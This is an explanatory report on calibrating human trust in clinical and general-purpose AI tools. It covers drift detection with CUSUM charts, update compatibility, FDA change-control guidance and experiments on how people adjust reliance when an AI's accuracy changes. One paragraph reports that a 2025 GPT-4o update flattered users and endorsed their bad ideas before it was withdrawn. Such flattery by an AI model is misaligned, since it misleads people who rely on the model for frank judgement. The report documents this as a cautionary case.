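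A detector tuned to a large deterioration takes longer to detect a smaller one. If the tool's error rate rises only to 15%, the same as the clinician's, the points for errors and correct answers almost cancel out. The total then rises and falls, and reaches 4 mainly by chance, after about 50 cases on average instead of 17.

A chart for the whole hospital can also hide a problem in one part of it. Suppose both scanners start with a 6% error rate and only the portable one degrades, to 28%. The overall error rate rises to 10.4%, and at that rate the detector's total falls on average. The hospital needs a separate chart for each scanner to notice the change reliably. But each extra chart adds false alarms, which is another reason to keep the candidate list short.

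Simulations suggest that the method works, within limits. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to the *sensitivity* of cancer-detection software, the share of cancers it finds. The charts caught lasting drops quickly, with few false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models across patient groups, had more mixed results when it compared three alarm thresholds over 48 runs with artificially added drift. In some patient groups the detector missed drift but rarely raised a false alarm, while in others it caught every drift but raised false alarms, so *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold. It also warns that average detection delays can be misleading. A strict threshold misses some drifts altogether, and the average leaves these out because they have no delay, which makes the detector look faster than it is.

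### When the right answer comes late or never

CUSUM on errors works only if somebody knows which readings were wrong. For fractures, finding out may take weeks, because the hospital discovers a missed fracture when the patient returns in pain. Some patients go to another hospital or never return.

The most dependable remedy is to have experts re-read a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for images that the software has labelled normal, because no radiologist would otherwise see them. Sampling lengthens the delay, though, because the 17 cases in the earlier calculation must all have a known answer. If the invented hospital re-reads one portable image in 20, the tool will have processed about 340 degraded images and made about 95 errors before the alarm goes off.

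A hospital can also monitor a tool's outputs, which are available immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used CUSUM charts to look for a rise or fall in how often each commercial chest X-ray program reported a given finding. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But a sudden rise in reported fractures might mean that the tool has drifted or that more people are falling on icy pavements. The FAMOS charts adjusted for patients' age and sex, which would not account for the weather. Rates also stay the same when errors cancel out, as when a tool starts missing ten fractures a week and reporting ten that don't exist. The monitoring system deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers collected one site's data too late to reanalyse its charts. To investigate an alarm, a hospital therefore has to keep the outputs for longer than the alarm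 takes to arrive.

Disagreement between the clinician and the tool is another stand-in, and it takes no extra work to collect if clinicians record their own readings. They should do so before they see the tool's answer. Otherwise, clinicians who over-trust the tool will agree with its mistakes, and disagreement will stay low when it should rise. Even when readings are recorded first, a rise can have several causes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI "judge", a model that grades another AI's output. A rise could come from the judge, the clinical system it grades or a change in the mix of cases, so the alarm should start a review of all three. The paper also warns against switching off a faulty judge at once if it has been blocking unsafe outputs, since the hospital would lose that protection.

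It is hard to say how well any of this works in ordinary hospitals. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few reports of practical experience beyond the one they describe in *State of the AI*, which covers how the Mayo Clinic monitors its radiology software. The clinic has put 17 algorithms into practice since 2019.

### What one flag is worth

A CUSUM chart monitors a stream of cases, while other detectors check each case separately, for instance by flagging an image that looks unlike the model's training images. These detectors could warn a clinician in time to change her mind about that image, but most of their warnings may be wrong.

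A detector with respectable error rates can still be wrong most of the time it flags an image. For example, a detector might catch 90% of degraded images and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 images are degraded in some way that hurts the tool's performance, the detector would flag 45 of them and 95 of the 950 normal ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, would be right.

Clinicians would think even less of the flags, because they notice whether the tool was wrong, not whether the image was degraded. If the tool errs on 28% of degraded images and 6% of normal ones, the 140 flagged images contain about 18 errors. Seven times out of eight, a clinician who responds to a flag will find that the tool was right. A designer can work out these numbers before building anything. The section on delivering information covers how people react to such warnings.

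Cutting wrong flags helps more than catching the last few degraded images. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal images instead of 10%, the share of its flags that were right would rise from 32% to about 83%. If it caught every degraded image but still wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones, that share would rise only to 34%. Where a condition is visible in the data, such as the name of the scanner, the system can read it directly and needs no detector.

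Frequent checking leads to more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with several detectors. One popular detector, the population stability index, compares recent inputs with a baseline. It raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples, and a small clinic might take weeks to collect 200 portable images. A Bonferroni correction substantially reduced the false alarms, but the detectors then often missed real drift.

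### Updates that raise accuracy and hurt the team

The timing of an update is easier to identify than the timing of drift, at least if the vendor announces the update. Vendors usually present updates as improvements, but a more accurate model can still make the human-AI team perform worse if the person has learned when to rely on the old version.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in an experiment published at the AAAI conference in 2019 and in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier. The classifier's errors followed a pattern, called its *error boundary*, so participants could learn from experience when to accept its advice. It was right 80% of the time for the first half. At the 75th decision, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

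The team did better than before the update when the new version introduced no errors in cases the old version had handled correctly, and worse when it introduced such errors, even though the AI had become more accurate. The plotted results show people learning the original pattern, reaching a steady level of performance, doing worse after the update and then becoming steady again.

Bansal and colleagues measure this by running both versions on the same cases:

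$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

A compatibility score of 100% means that the new version makes no new mistakes. The score can't be calculated from the two versions' accuracy alone. An update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% could score 100%, or it could make all of its errors, 15 in every 100 cases, among the 80 that the old version got right. Its score would then be 65/80, or 81%.

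The invented update shows how this could harm a hospital. The tool's accuracy on the usual scanner is 94% before and after the update, so per-condition testing finds no change there. Suppose that before the update, all 60 errors in every 1,000 images were on wrists. Clinicians have learned to check wrists and accept everything else, and as in the earlier example, checking corrects 60% of errors, leaving 24. The update fixes 25 of the wrist errors and adds 25 on ankles. Compatibility is high, at 915/940 or 97%, but clinicians now catch 21 of the 35 remaining wrist errors and none of the ankle errors, so 39 errors get through instead of 24.

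Two practical steps follow. The hospital or vendor should keep a set of past cases with known answers, run each new version on them, and look at the newly wrong ones for something they have in common. Here, the body part would stand out, and "ankle images, since the update" would go on the list as a new calibration point. The vendor can also train for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for errors on cases that the old version got right:

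$$\text{training loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{loss on cases the old version got right}$$

Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ improves compatibility but somewhat reduces accuracy. In simulated updates across three high-stakes domains, retraining on more data without the penalty raised accuracy but could leave compatibility surprisingly low.

A low score matters only if people relied on the old version in the affected cases, and those cases differ from person to person. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore weights the penalty towards each user's own cases. In one of its tests, choosing the best of eight variants for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely and some variants made it worse. Personal versions would also be awkward in a hospital, where colleagues share advice about what the tool gets wrong.

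### What regulators ask of a planned update

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software, before they go on sale. A significant change normally needs another review. Because repeated reviews would discourage frequent improvements, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again each time.

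FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains in detail what each should contain. The changes it allows include support for new makes and models of imaging equipment, so the invented vendor could have included its fix for portable images in such a plan.

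The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous one, because a series of small losses could otherwise go unnoticed. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

The advice on telling users is the most useful part for someone designing around calibration points. The FDA expects the manufacturer to describe any differences in performance and the known problems that the update addresses. Its example questions include how users will see the version number when they review the device's output, whether they can decline an update, and whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version. A version number beside each result would fill the "signs" field that the hospital's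 designers had to leave empty in their update entry.

The guidance is not binding, and an update could meet a target for average accuracy while shifting errors to different cases. One example question nearly covers this: will the manufacturer rerun old patient data on the updated model, if possible, and report clinically meaningful differences? The same rerun would also provide the compatibility score wherever the hospital knows the right answers.

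### How far a list can cover a general-purpose model

A fracture tool takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a team may be able to list the main conditions that affect it. A general-purpose language model accepts anything a user types and may answer the same question differently the next time. Its failures are scattered, and two requests that look alike to a user can get answers of very different quality. The model may also come from another company, which can replace it without the product's maker changing anything.

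In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The agency concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). It suggests testing these products on a sample of what they will face, somewhat as medical schools examine students, and then trying them on real cases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one option, "shadow deployment", in which the product runs alongside real work without affecting any patient. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the tests periodically and have clinicians review samples of the output.

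An exam of this kind estimates how often the model fails, but it may reveal little about which requests it fails on. If a model handles 300 randomly chosen requests without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But it might still fail on nearly every request of some rare type that the sample missed. A user who knows only the overall failure rate therefore has no calibration point to act on.

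In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The update was a calibration point for anyone who relied on ChatGPT for frank criticism of a business plan, but nothing on the screen indicated this.

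Lists remain useful if they cover one task at a time. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates, on four levels, how well developers understand and communicate an AI system's trustworthiness for a particular task. For bias and robustness, level 3 requires developers to measure several relevant dimensions and tell users the conditions in which they should and shouldn't use the system. Level 4 requires measurements of all known relevant dimensions, which Steinmetz and colleagues consider aspirational for most systems. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters could plausibly reach level 3 by testing it on long letters, scanned handwritten letters, and letters about several medical conditions at once, but it could not do the same for a model that staff might ask anything.

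Frequent model replacement also limits the list. Suppose clinicians audit three summaries a week and the vendor replaces the model every six weeks. They will have audited 18 cases by the time the model changes, barely enough for the CUSUM with a threshold of 4 to catch even a large deterioration. After the update, the existing entries describe a version that is no longer running, so each entry should carry a version number and count as unconfirmed until somebody has retested it.

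Retesting depends on knowing that the model has changed. The FDA has asked how device makers can detect and respond to updates by the companies that supply their models, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require notice of every change or let the buyer stay on a fixed version for a time. As a technical control, the hospital could send the model the same few dozen test letters every night and compare the summaries with earlier ones. The model's wording varies even when the model hasn't changed, so the hospital should compare facts, such as whether each summary includes the right drug and dose. By the next morning, this would catch a replacement that affected those letters, but it could easily miss one that worsened summaries only for patients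 unlike those in the test set.

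## How people adjust, unaided, when performance drops or improves

Until an alarm goes off or the vendor announces an update, people using an AI tool have to notice for themselves that it has become worse or better. Researchers test whether they can by changing an AI's accuracy without telling participants, or by giving it a good or bad track record, and then measuring how much participants follow its advice. The results depend heavily on whether participants find out the right answers.

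### With and without the right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had each participant answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with the language model GPT-4.5 and answer those again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

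In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, they didn't. The figures are the shares who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Told the right answers (123 students) | Not told (128 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

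Students adjusted to the adviser's record only when they got feedback, and even then not nearly enough. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. Yet 61% of students still followed the adviser on the fifth question after seeing it get the first four wrong. They felt unsure about that question, so chance alone would have led about 40% to switch.

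The two experiments took place at different times, so a third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback. It also used a harder test, in which the adviser argued against an answer the student had got right and felt sure of. With feedback, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

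Students without feedback did resist some individual errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, they sided with the always-wrong adviser in 53% of their disagreements with it and with the always-right one in 83%. Afterwards they also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often. But none of this made them warier on the fifth question.

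People also tended to trust the AI from the start. In a fourth experiment, with feedback and a newer model, GPT-5, participants sided with the model in 83% of disagreements on the first question, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in these systems as evidence comes in, and gain little. In one of their exploratory comparisons, however, trust rose from 74% to 90% after four right answers. Either way, designers can't assume that new users will be cautious before they have seen the system perform well.

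### Beliefs that stay put

Feedback helps only if people use it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with AI help, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each time, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

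The analysis compares these reports with those of an ideal learner, who treats her initial expectation as if it came from $S$ earlier cases. If she starts by expecting an accuracy of $p_0$ and then sees $c$ correct answers and $f$ errors, her new estimate should be

$$\frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}.$$

With $S = 10$ and an initial expectation of 80%, one error should lower her estimate to about 73%, and one correct answer should raise it to about 82%.

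On average, participants' reports moved about half as far as the ideal learner's, but 67.3% of the reports didn't change at all. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as the ideal. The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people adjusted because it leaves out every time they should have changed their report and didn't. Biswas and colleagues offer it only as a description.

They also distinguish three ways adjustment can fail: a person's belief may not change, it may change too little, or it may change without affecting what the person does. Each calls for a different remedy. Someone whose belief doesn't change might need a running summary of the AI's results, while someone who already knows the AI has been failing might need help turning that knowledge into a decision. But the distinction is an argument about what to look for, and the experiment did not sort people into three types.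 Many participants' reports stayed flat in one task but not in the others.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy can change without their reports changing, because few would bother to move a slider from 80 to 82. But reluctance to make small adjustments can't fully explain the unchanged reports. Participants who never moved the slider in 30 decisions started about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and were still about 30 points away at the end of each task. The others also started about 30 points away but finished about 21 points away.

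The AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout this experiment, so participants were learning about a new system, which is a different problem from noticing that a familiar one has changed.

### When performance drops

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) draws on experiments that Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2022. Across three experiments, 240 students classified ships on a display with help from an automated aid. After each ship, they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time. In one experiment, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 ships for one group and 60% for another. For the remaining 80 ships, it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody told the students about the change.

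On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never quite got there. The most recent outcome also had a large effect. A simple learning rule, the *delta rule*, produces this sort of behaviour:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate})$$

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the user learns. Suppose reliability falls from 90% to 75%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a user needs about 14 cases to close half the gap between her estimate and the new reliability. With $\alpha = 0.3$ she needs two, but a single error drops her estimate from 90% to 63% even when reliability hasn't changed. Control charts involve the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. The version that fitted the students best combines a slow learner with a fast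 one that takes over when outcomes become surprising, although Strickland and colleagues found that individuals differed a great deal.

Participants in the ship task saw the right answer after every case, and the aid changed for all ships at once. Clinicians in the invented hospital have neither advantage. Only one image in five is portable, so a clinician learning at the slower speed would need about 70 images to see 14 portable ones, and would need to know the right answer for all 14. She would also have to keep a separate estimate for each scanner. If she keeps only one, it will settle near the tool's overall accuracy, which is wrong for both scanners.

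Sudden failures are even harder to adjust to. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group of students got feedback and had an adviser that was right on the first four questions and wrong on the fifth. Their own answer to the fifth question had been right, and like the other students they were typically about 95% sure of it, but two-thirds of them gave it up, compared with 38% of students who had heard the same four right answers without feedback. The groups were small, at roughly 40 to 60 people each, but it makes sense that feedback would leave people more exposed to a sudden change, since they had just learned from it that the adviser was reliable. The adviser's arguing also mattered. When a one-line message stating the answer replaced the conversation, only 25% of the students with feedback gave in after four right answers.

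Studies of slow declines have produced conflicting results, and most come from one research group at Dalhousie University in Canada. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to judge which colour dominated an image, with an aid recommending an answer. As the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% over 300 images, trust in it fell too. But trust also fell in a second group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%, so tedium may have caused some of the decline.

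*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated the task with 80 people, lowering the aid's reliability by 10 points after every 50 images for one group and raising it for the other. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing the aid's recommendation, but never learned who was right. This time, trust stayed level in both groups. With each drop in reliability, people became about 3 percentage points less likely to switch to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs, and with each rise, about 2 points more likely. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable, but the change within each group was not.

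That small change may not involve any learning about the aid. A good aid mostly disagrees with people when they are wrong, which may also be when they are less sure of themselves and readier to switch. Final accuracy also rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but this would happen even if people never changed how often they followed it.

Missing feedback does not appear to be the only obstacle. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the right answer after every image, and trust still didn't follow reliability. People whose aid began at 100% reliability trusted it more throughout, including at the end, when it was no better than chance.

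This is hard to reconcile with the ship experiments, where feedback did lead people to adjust. One possible reason is that the participants answered different questions. Those in the ship experiments estimated the probability that the next answer would be right, while Holland and Neyedli's rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system". People may revise a specific prediction without changing their general attitude. Jones and colleagues compared advisers that were always right with ones that were always wrong, a difference much easier to notice than a drop of 10 points every 50 images.

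Researchers also disagree about whether early or late failures reduce trust more. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) cite one robot study in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust the most and another in which severe errors at the start did. In their experiment, 364 people played the part of military operators or social media moderators and watched a classifier label 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, at the start, at the end or at a random point. They found that trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy. They warn that a designer could shape trust by arranging for a session to end well. This matters to a hospital when a vendor's demonstration ends with a run of perfect readings.

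People don't encounter some performance drops while they are learning to use a system. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and then used it on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system no longer included limitations they had never encountered on the road. Walker and colleagues therefore argue for measuring experience by the variety of situations a driver has encountered, since someone who has used the system only on clear motorways is still inexperienced with it in fog.

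### When performance improves

Trust seems to recover more slowly than it falls. In the driving experiment in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants lost trust sharply when the automation performed badly at one intersection and regained it gradually over the next three. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* measured trust in the signals that automated vehicles display to pedestrians. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after pedestrians saw the signals work, then fell to 4.04, below its starting level, after some signals malfunctioned.

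*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reports the same pattern from earlier research, in which failures changed people's trust more than successes did. It also reports that people adjust their trust less as they gain experience, at least when reliability stays constant. That would make a late change in reliability harder to adjust to than an early one.

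This asymmetry is partly reasonable. The ideal learner who expected 80% accuracy lowered her estimate by 7 points after an error and raised it by only 2 after a correct answer, because the error was more surprising. But as Marusich and colleagues point out, most of these studies used a system whose reliability never changed. When such a system happens to fail, a steep loss of trust is partly an overreaction, and the slow recovery corrects it. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how people respond when a system has really improved.

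The colour experiments do include real improvements. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but increased when it rose from 70% to 100%. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues tested systems of varied accuracy and suggest that trust grows with use when accuracy is above about 70% and shrinks when it is below. That figure may not apply to other tasks, but a bad start does seem to harm trust even after the system improves. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only once it is reliable enough. The invented hospital could follow this advice by switching the tool off for portable images until the vendor has fixed it.

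The experiments that changed reliability in both directions during a session compare as follows:

| Experiment | Right answers given? | Reliability fell | Reliability rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | 100→50%: trust fell | 50→100%: trust fell; 70→100%: trust rose |
| Holland and colleagues | No | 100→50%: trust level, advice followed slightly less | 50→100%: trust level, advice followed slightly more |
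| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | 100→50%: trust stayed higher | 50→100%: trust stayed lower |
| Strickland and colleagues | Yes | 90→75%: estimates followed, late and incompletely | 60→75%: estimates followed, late and incompletely |

It is not settled whether people always adjust more slowly to improvements than to drops. Only the group that started at 50% in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment clearly shows trust failing to recover as the system improved. Holland and Neyedli found less asymmetry, since their participants kept roughly their starting level of trust whether the aid improved or got worse.

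### Why an improvement is easy to miss

Everyone in these experiments kept seeing the aid's recommendations, but at work, people who distrust a tool can stop looking at it. They then have no way to see for themselves that it has improved, whereas people who still rely on a tool encounter its new errors as they use it.

The invented clinician is in this position if she goes on reading portable images alone after the update.

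Even if she does glance at the tool's answers, each correct one is only weak evidence that the tool has improved. When accuracy rises from 72% to 91%, a correct answer becomes only 1.26 times as likely. When accuracy drops from 94% to 72%, an error becomes 4.7 times as likely, so even one is a fair warning. She would need to see about seven correct answers in a row to have as much evidence of the improvement as one error gives of the drop, and even the improved tool has only about a 50% chance of getting seven in a row right.

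She also has to know that the answers are correct. If the tool disagrees with her about a portable image and nobody finds out who was right, she will naturally assume that the tool is wrong again. That assumption was usually correct before the update, when the tool was right in only 31% of their disagreements, but now the tool is right in 64% of them. Both figures assume that an image either shows a fracture or doesn't, and that her errors are unrelated to the tool's. Her only clue to the improvement is that they disagree less often, on about 11 portable images in 50 instead of 17.

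People may not give an AI much credit even for successes they can see. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with an adviser, who in some conditions had help from an AI. When the adviser made a mistake, trust in the adviser fell, but seeing the AI correct it did not raise trust in the AI. This evidence is indirect because participants did not use the AI themselves and its reliability never changed.

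### Is temporary over-trust necessary?

If people learn about a system only by relying on it, someone has to rely on it before the evidence justifies doing so. Collins and Juvina (2021) make this argument in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, against the usual view that miscalibrated trust is always harmful. They start from the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. After many rounds of mutual betrayal, neither player has any reason to trust the other. If their trust were calibrated, they would keep betraying each other, because the pattern ends only when one player cooperates anyway and the other responds.

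To test whether people take such risks, Collins and Juvina invented an investment game. In each of 120 rounds, a participant divided 40 points between themselves and up to three partners. The partners were all computer scripts, although the researchers told half the participants that the partners were people. Each partner received four times the points a participant sent and returned some of them. One partner was available every round, one about every third round and one about every sixth. For the first 70 rounds, each partner returned three points for every point sent. After that, each returned only one on average, so participants no longer gained anything by investing.

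When the returns dropped, participants quickly sent fewer points to the partner they had trusted most. They also briefly sent more to the two they had trusted least. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to build new trust where it was lacking.

The evidence for that interpretation is weak. Of the 44 people recruited, 11 were excluded because their choices looked erratic. The increase was so small and brief that the main statistical analysis did not detect it. The experiment also could not show that over-trust is beneficial, because the partners were scripted to get worse and never responded to the extra points.

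The game is also a poor model of safety-critical work. Trusting a person may make them more trustworthy, but a clinician's trust does not make a fracture tool more accurate. Players who took a chance on a partner in the later rounds also lost nothing on average, because the points came back. If the clinician follows the tool on 50 portable images in the hope that an update has fixed it, and it hasn't, she can expect to lose six or seven correct readings, each of which could mean a patient is sent home with a broken bone.

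Unless someone checks the tool's answers again, the clinician will keep distrusting it on portable images. She can check them without trusting or relying on the tool, by writing down her own reading before she sees the tool's and asking a colleague to settle disagreements. On 50 portable images after the update, that means about 11 second opinions. The investment game could not separate testing a partner from trusting one, because sending points was the only way to learn about a partner and Collins and Juvina used those points to measure trust.

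This kind of test is impossible in some settings. A driver can't find out how a car's emergency braking performs by braking first and then checking what the system would have done. The manufacturer has to gather that evidence on a test track, where misplaced trust in the system hurts nobody.

### What can be left to the user

The clinician's experience with her image-sharpening program shows unaided adjustment at its best. She learned to switch it off for portable images because she could see the false edges as soon as it drew them and could tell from the scanner's name when to expect them. When errors are that quick to see, and happen often enough in a condition people can recognise, a designer can reasonably expect users to find the calibration point on their own, though probably only after a number of errors.

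She can learn much less from using the fracture tool. A missed fracture may be discovered weeks later, if at all, and by then she may not remember which scanner took the image or what result the tool gave. She is unlikely to notice a gradual decline, and she won't be prepared for a failure she has read about but never seen. If the vendor of the sharpening program fixes the false edges, she will be among the last to find out, because she has turned the program off for the images where they appeared.

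## Specifying what the user needs to know at each point

If users can't discover a calibration point themselves, somebody has to tell them about it. The invented hospital's designers have a list of candidate calibration points and some measurements, but these are little use to a clinician reading an X-ray. The designers have to choose which points deserve her attention, then write down what she should learn about each one and when.

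### Which points to specify

The MITRE team faced a similar choice when planning interviews, which are too short to cover everything. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) proposes a quick triage to narrow the interview to three to five themes, selecting those that come up often, are hard to get right or are critical to success.

A designer can be more exact about calibration points by estimating the loss each one causes. This takes five facts: whether the point changes the user's best choice, how often it occurs, how much harm results if the user misses it, how long the user has to act, and whether the user would notice it unaided. The table below uses the first two and treats each point separately. Under the earlier figures for checking, clinicians should follow the tool when its reliability is above about 92%, read without it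 below about 74%, and check its answers in between. The last column gives the loss if clinicians keep their old habits, allowing for the time that checking takes.

| Point (invented) | Share of images | What the clinician should do | Correct readings lost per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner, before the update | 20% | Read alone instead of following | 26 |
| Portable scanner, after the update | 20% | Check instead of reading alone | 13 |
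| Usual scanner, if accuracy falls from 94% to 90% | 80% | Check instead of following | 10 |
| Ankles on the usual scanner, after the update | 12% | Check instead of following | 6 |
| Usual scanner, if accuracy falls from 94% to 93% | 80% | Carry on following | 0 |

The fall to 93% comes off the shortlist because it shouldn't change what clinicians do. They should trust the tool slightly less, but a notice would take up their attention without helping them.

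The other facts can change the order. Suppose half the clinicians would already distrust the tool on portable images because they remember the trouble with the sharpening program. A notice about the portable scanner would then save about 13 readings per 1,000 instead of 26. Hardly anyone would notice the improvement unaided, so announcing it properly is worth about as much as warning of the original weakness. The ankle errors matter more once the designers consider harm. If they are all missed fractures, and each counts double, checking ankle images saves the equivalent of about 18 readings instead of 6.

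The time available has to be considered separately from this calculation, because a warning that arrives too late prevents none of the loss. One of MITRE's general requirements is that the automation direct the operator's attention early enough for them to intervene effectively. A clinician can usually intervene until the patient goes home. MITRE also gives the example of an automatic landing system certified only for crosswinds of up to 10 knots. The pilot needs to know this limit before starting the approach. Some time-critical decisions leave no time for a useful message, and for these McDermott and colleagues advise designers to consider letting the automation make the final decision.

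### Eight questions for each entry

Each point on the shortlist gets an entry that answers these questions:

1. What changed?
2. Which tasks does it affect?
3. How much better or worse is the system now?
4. Why?
5. How sure is the system that this is happening?
6. How long will it last?
7. What should the user do now?
8. What will signal that it is over?

Designers can easily describe the size of a performance change unclearly. McDermott and colleagues illustrate calibrated trust with a targeting system that tells its user it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. The user learns where to be careful but can't compare the two figures, since accuracy also depends on false alarms. In a more useful example of theirs, a system is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain because it finds fewer of the targets in rain. A user who knows this can look for missed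 targets when it rains.

"How sure" needs care too, because it can mean several things. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, surveyed the extra information people need to judge an AI's recommendation. They found one study that used "confidence" to mean the system's past performance and another that used it to mean how closely the case matched the training data. An entry has to separate both of these from how certain it is that the calibration point has occurred. There is almost no doubt when the software reads the scanner's name from the image file, but when a detector flags an unusual image, the flag may well be wrong. Cancro and colleagues also warn that a high confidence score is worthless if the case is probably unlike anything in the training data.

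Even a complete entry describes a group of cases. Cancro and colleagues point out that a user can't tell from a test accuracy of 99% whether the current case is the one in a hundred that the system gets wrong. Likewise, the clinician can't tell from the 72% figure which portable images the tool has misread, so she has to be equally careful with all of them.

### Drops, drift, recoveries and updates

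After a sudden drop in AI performance, the user needs an instruction immediately, and the explanation can come later. McDermott and colleagues give the example of an operator losing the communication link to an autonomous system. A system that degrades gracefully alerts the operator to early signs of trouble, projects where it will be while the link is down and estimates when the link will return, so the operator can plan for the outage.

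Slow drift has no clear starting moment, and the alarm may come only after the tool has processed hundreds of images. A drift entry therefore has to include an estimate of when the decline began and what to do about the readings made since. The clinician needs to change how she reads the next image, and somebody has to arrange for the earlier ones to be read again.

A recovery closes an earlier entry, so the user should get the signal described in that entry. McDermott and colleagues suggest telling the operator shortly before a lost link comes back, so the operator can prepare to intervene if necessary. If a control chart triggered the alarm, a few correct readings shouldn't cancel it, because the running total can fall back below the threshold by chance. Clinicians who get a warning and an all-clear in the same afternoon may stop believing either. The hospital should decide in advance how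 many correct readings to require before giving the all-clear.

An update may improve the system on some tasks and make it worse on others, so a single entry has to cover both. The new behaviour lasts until the vendor replaces that version, which could be in six weeks or three years.

A clinician who distrusts the tool needs evidence from images like hers and a way to try it again without risk to patients. An announcement that the tool has improved is not enough to change her habits. For example, after the hospital confirms the improvement on 200 stored portable images, she could run the trial described earlier on 50 new ones, with a colleague settling disagreements.

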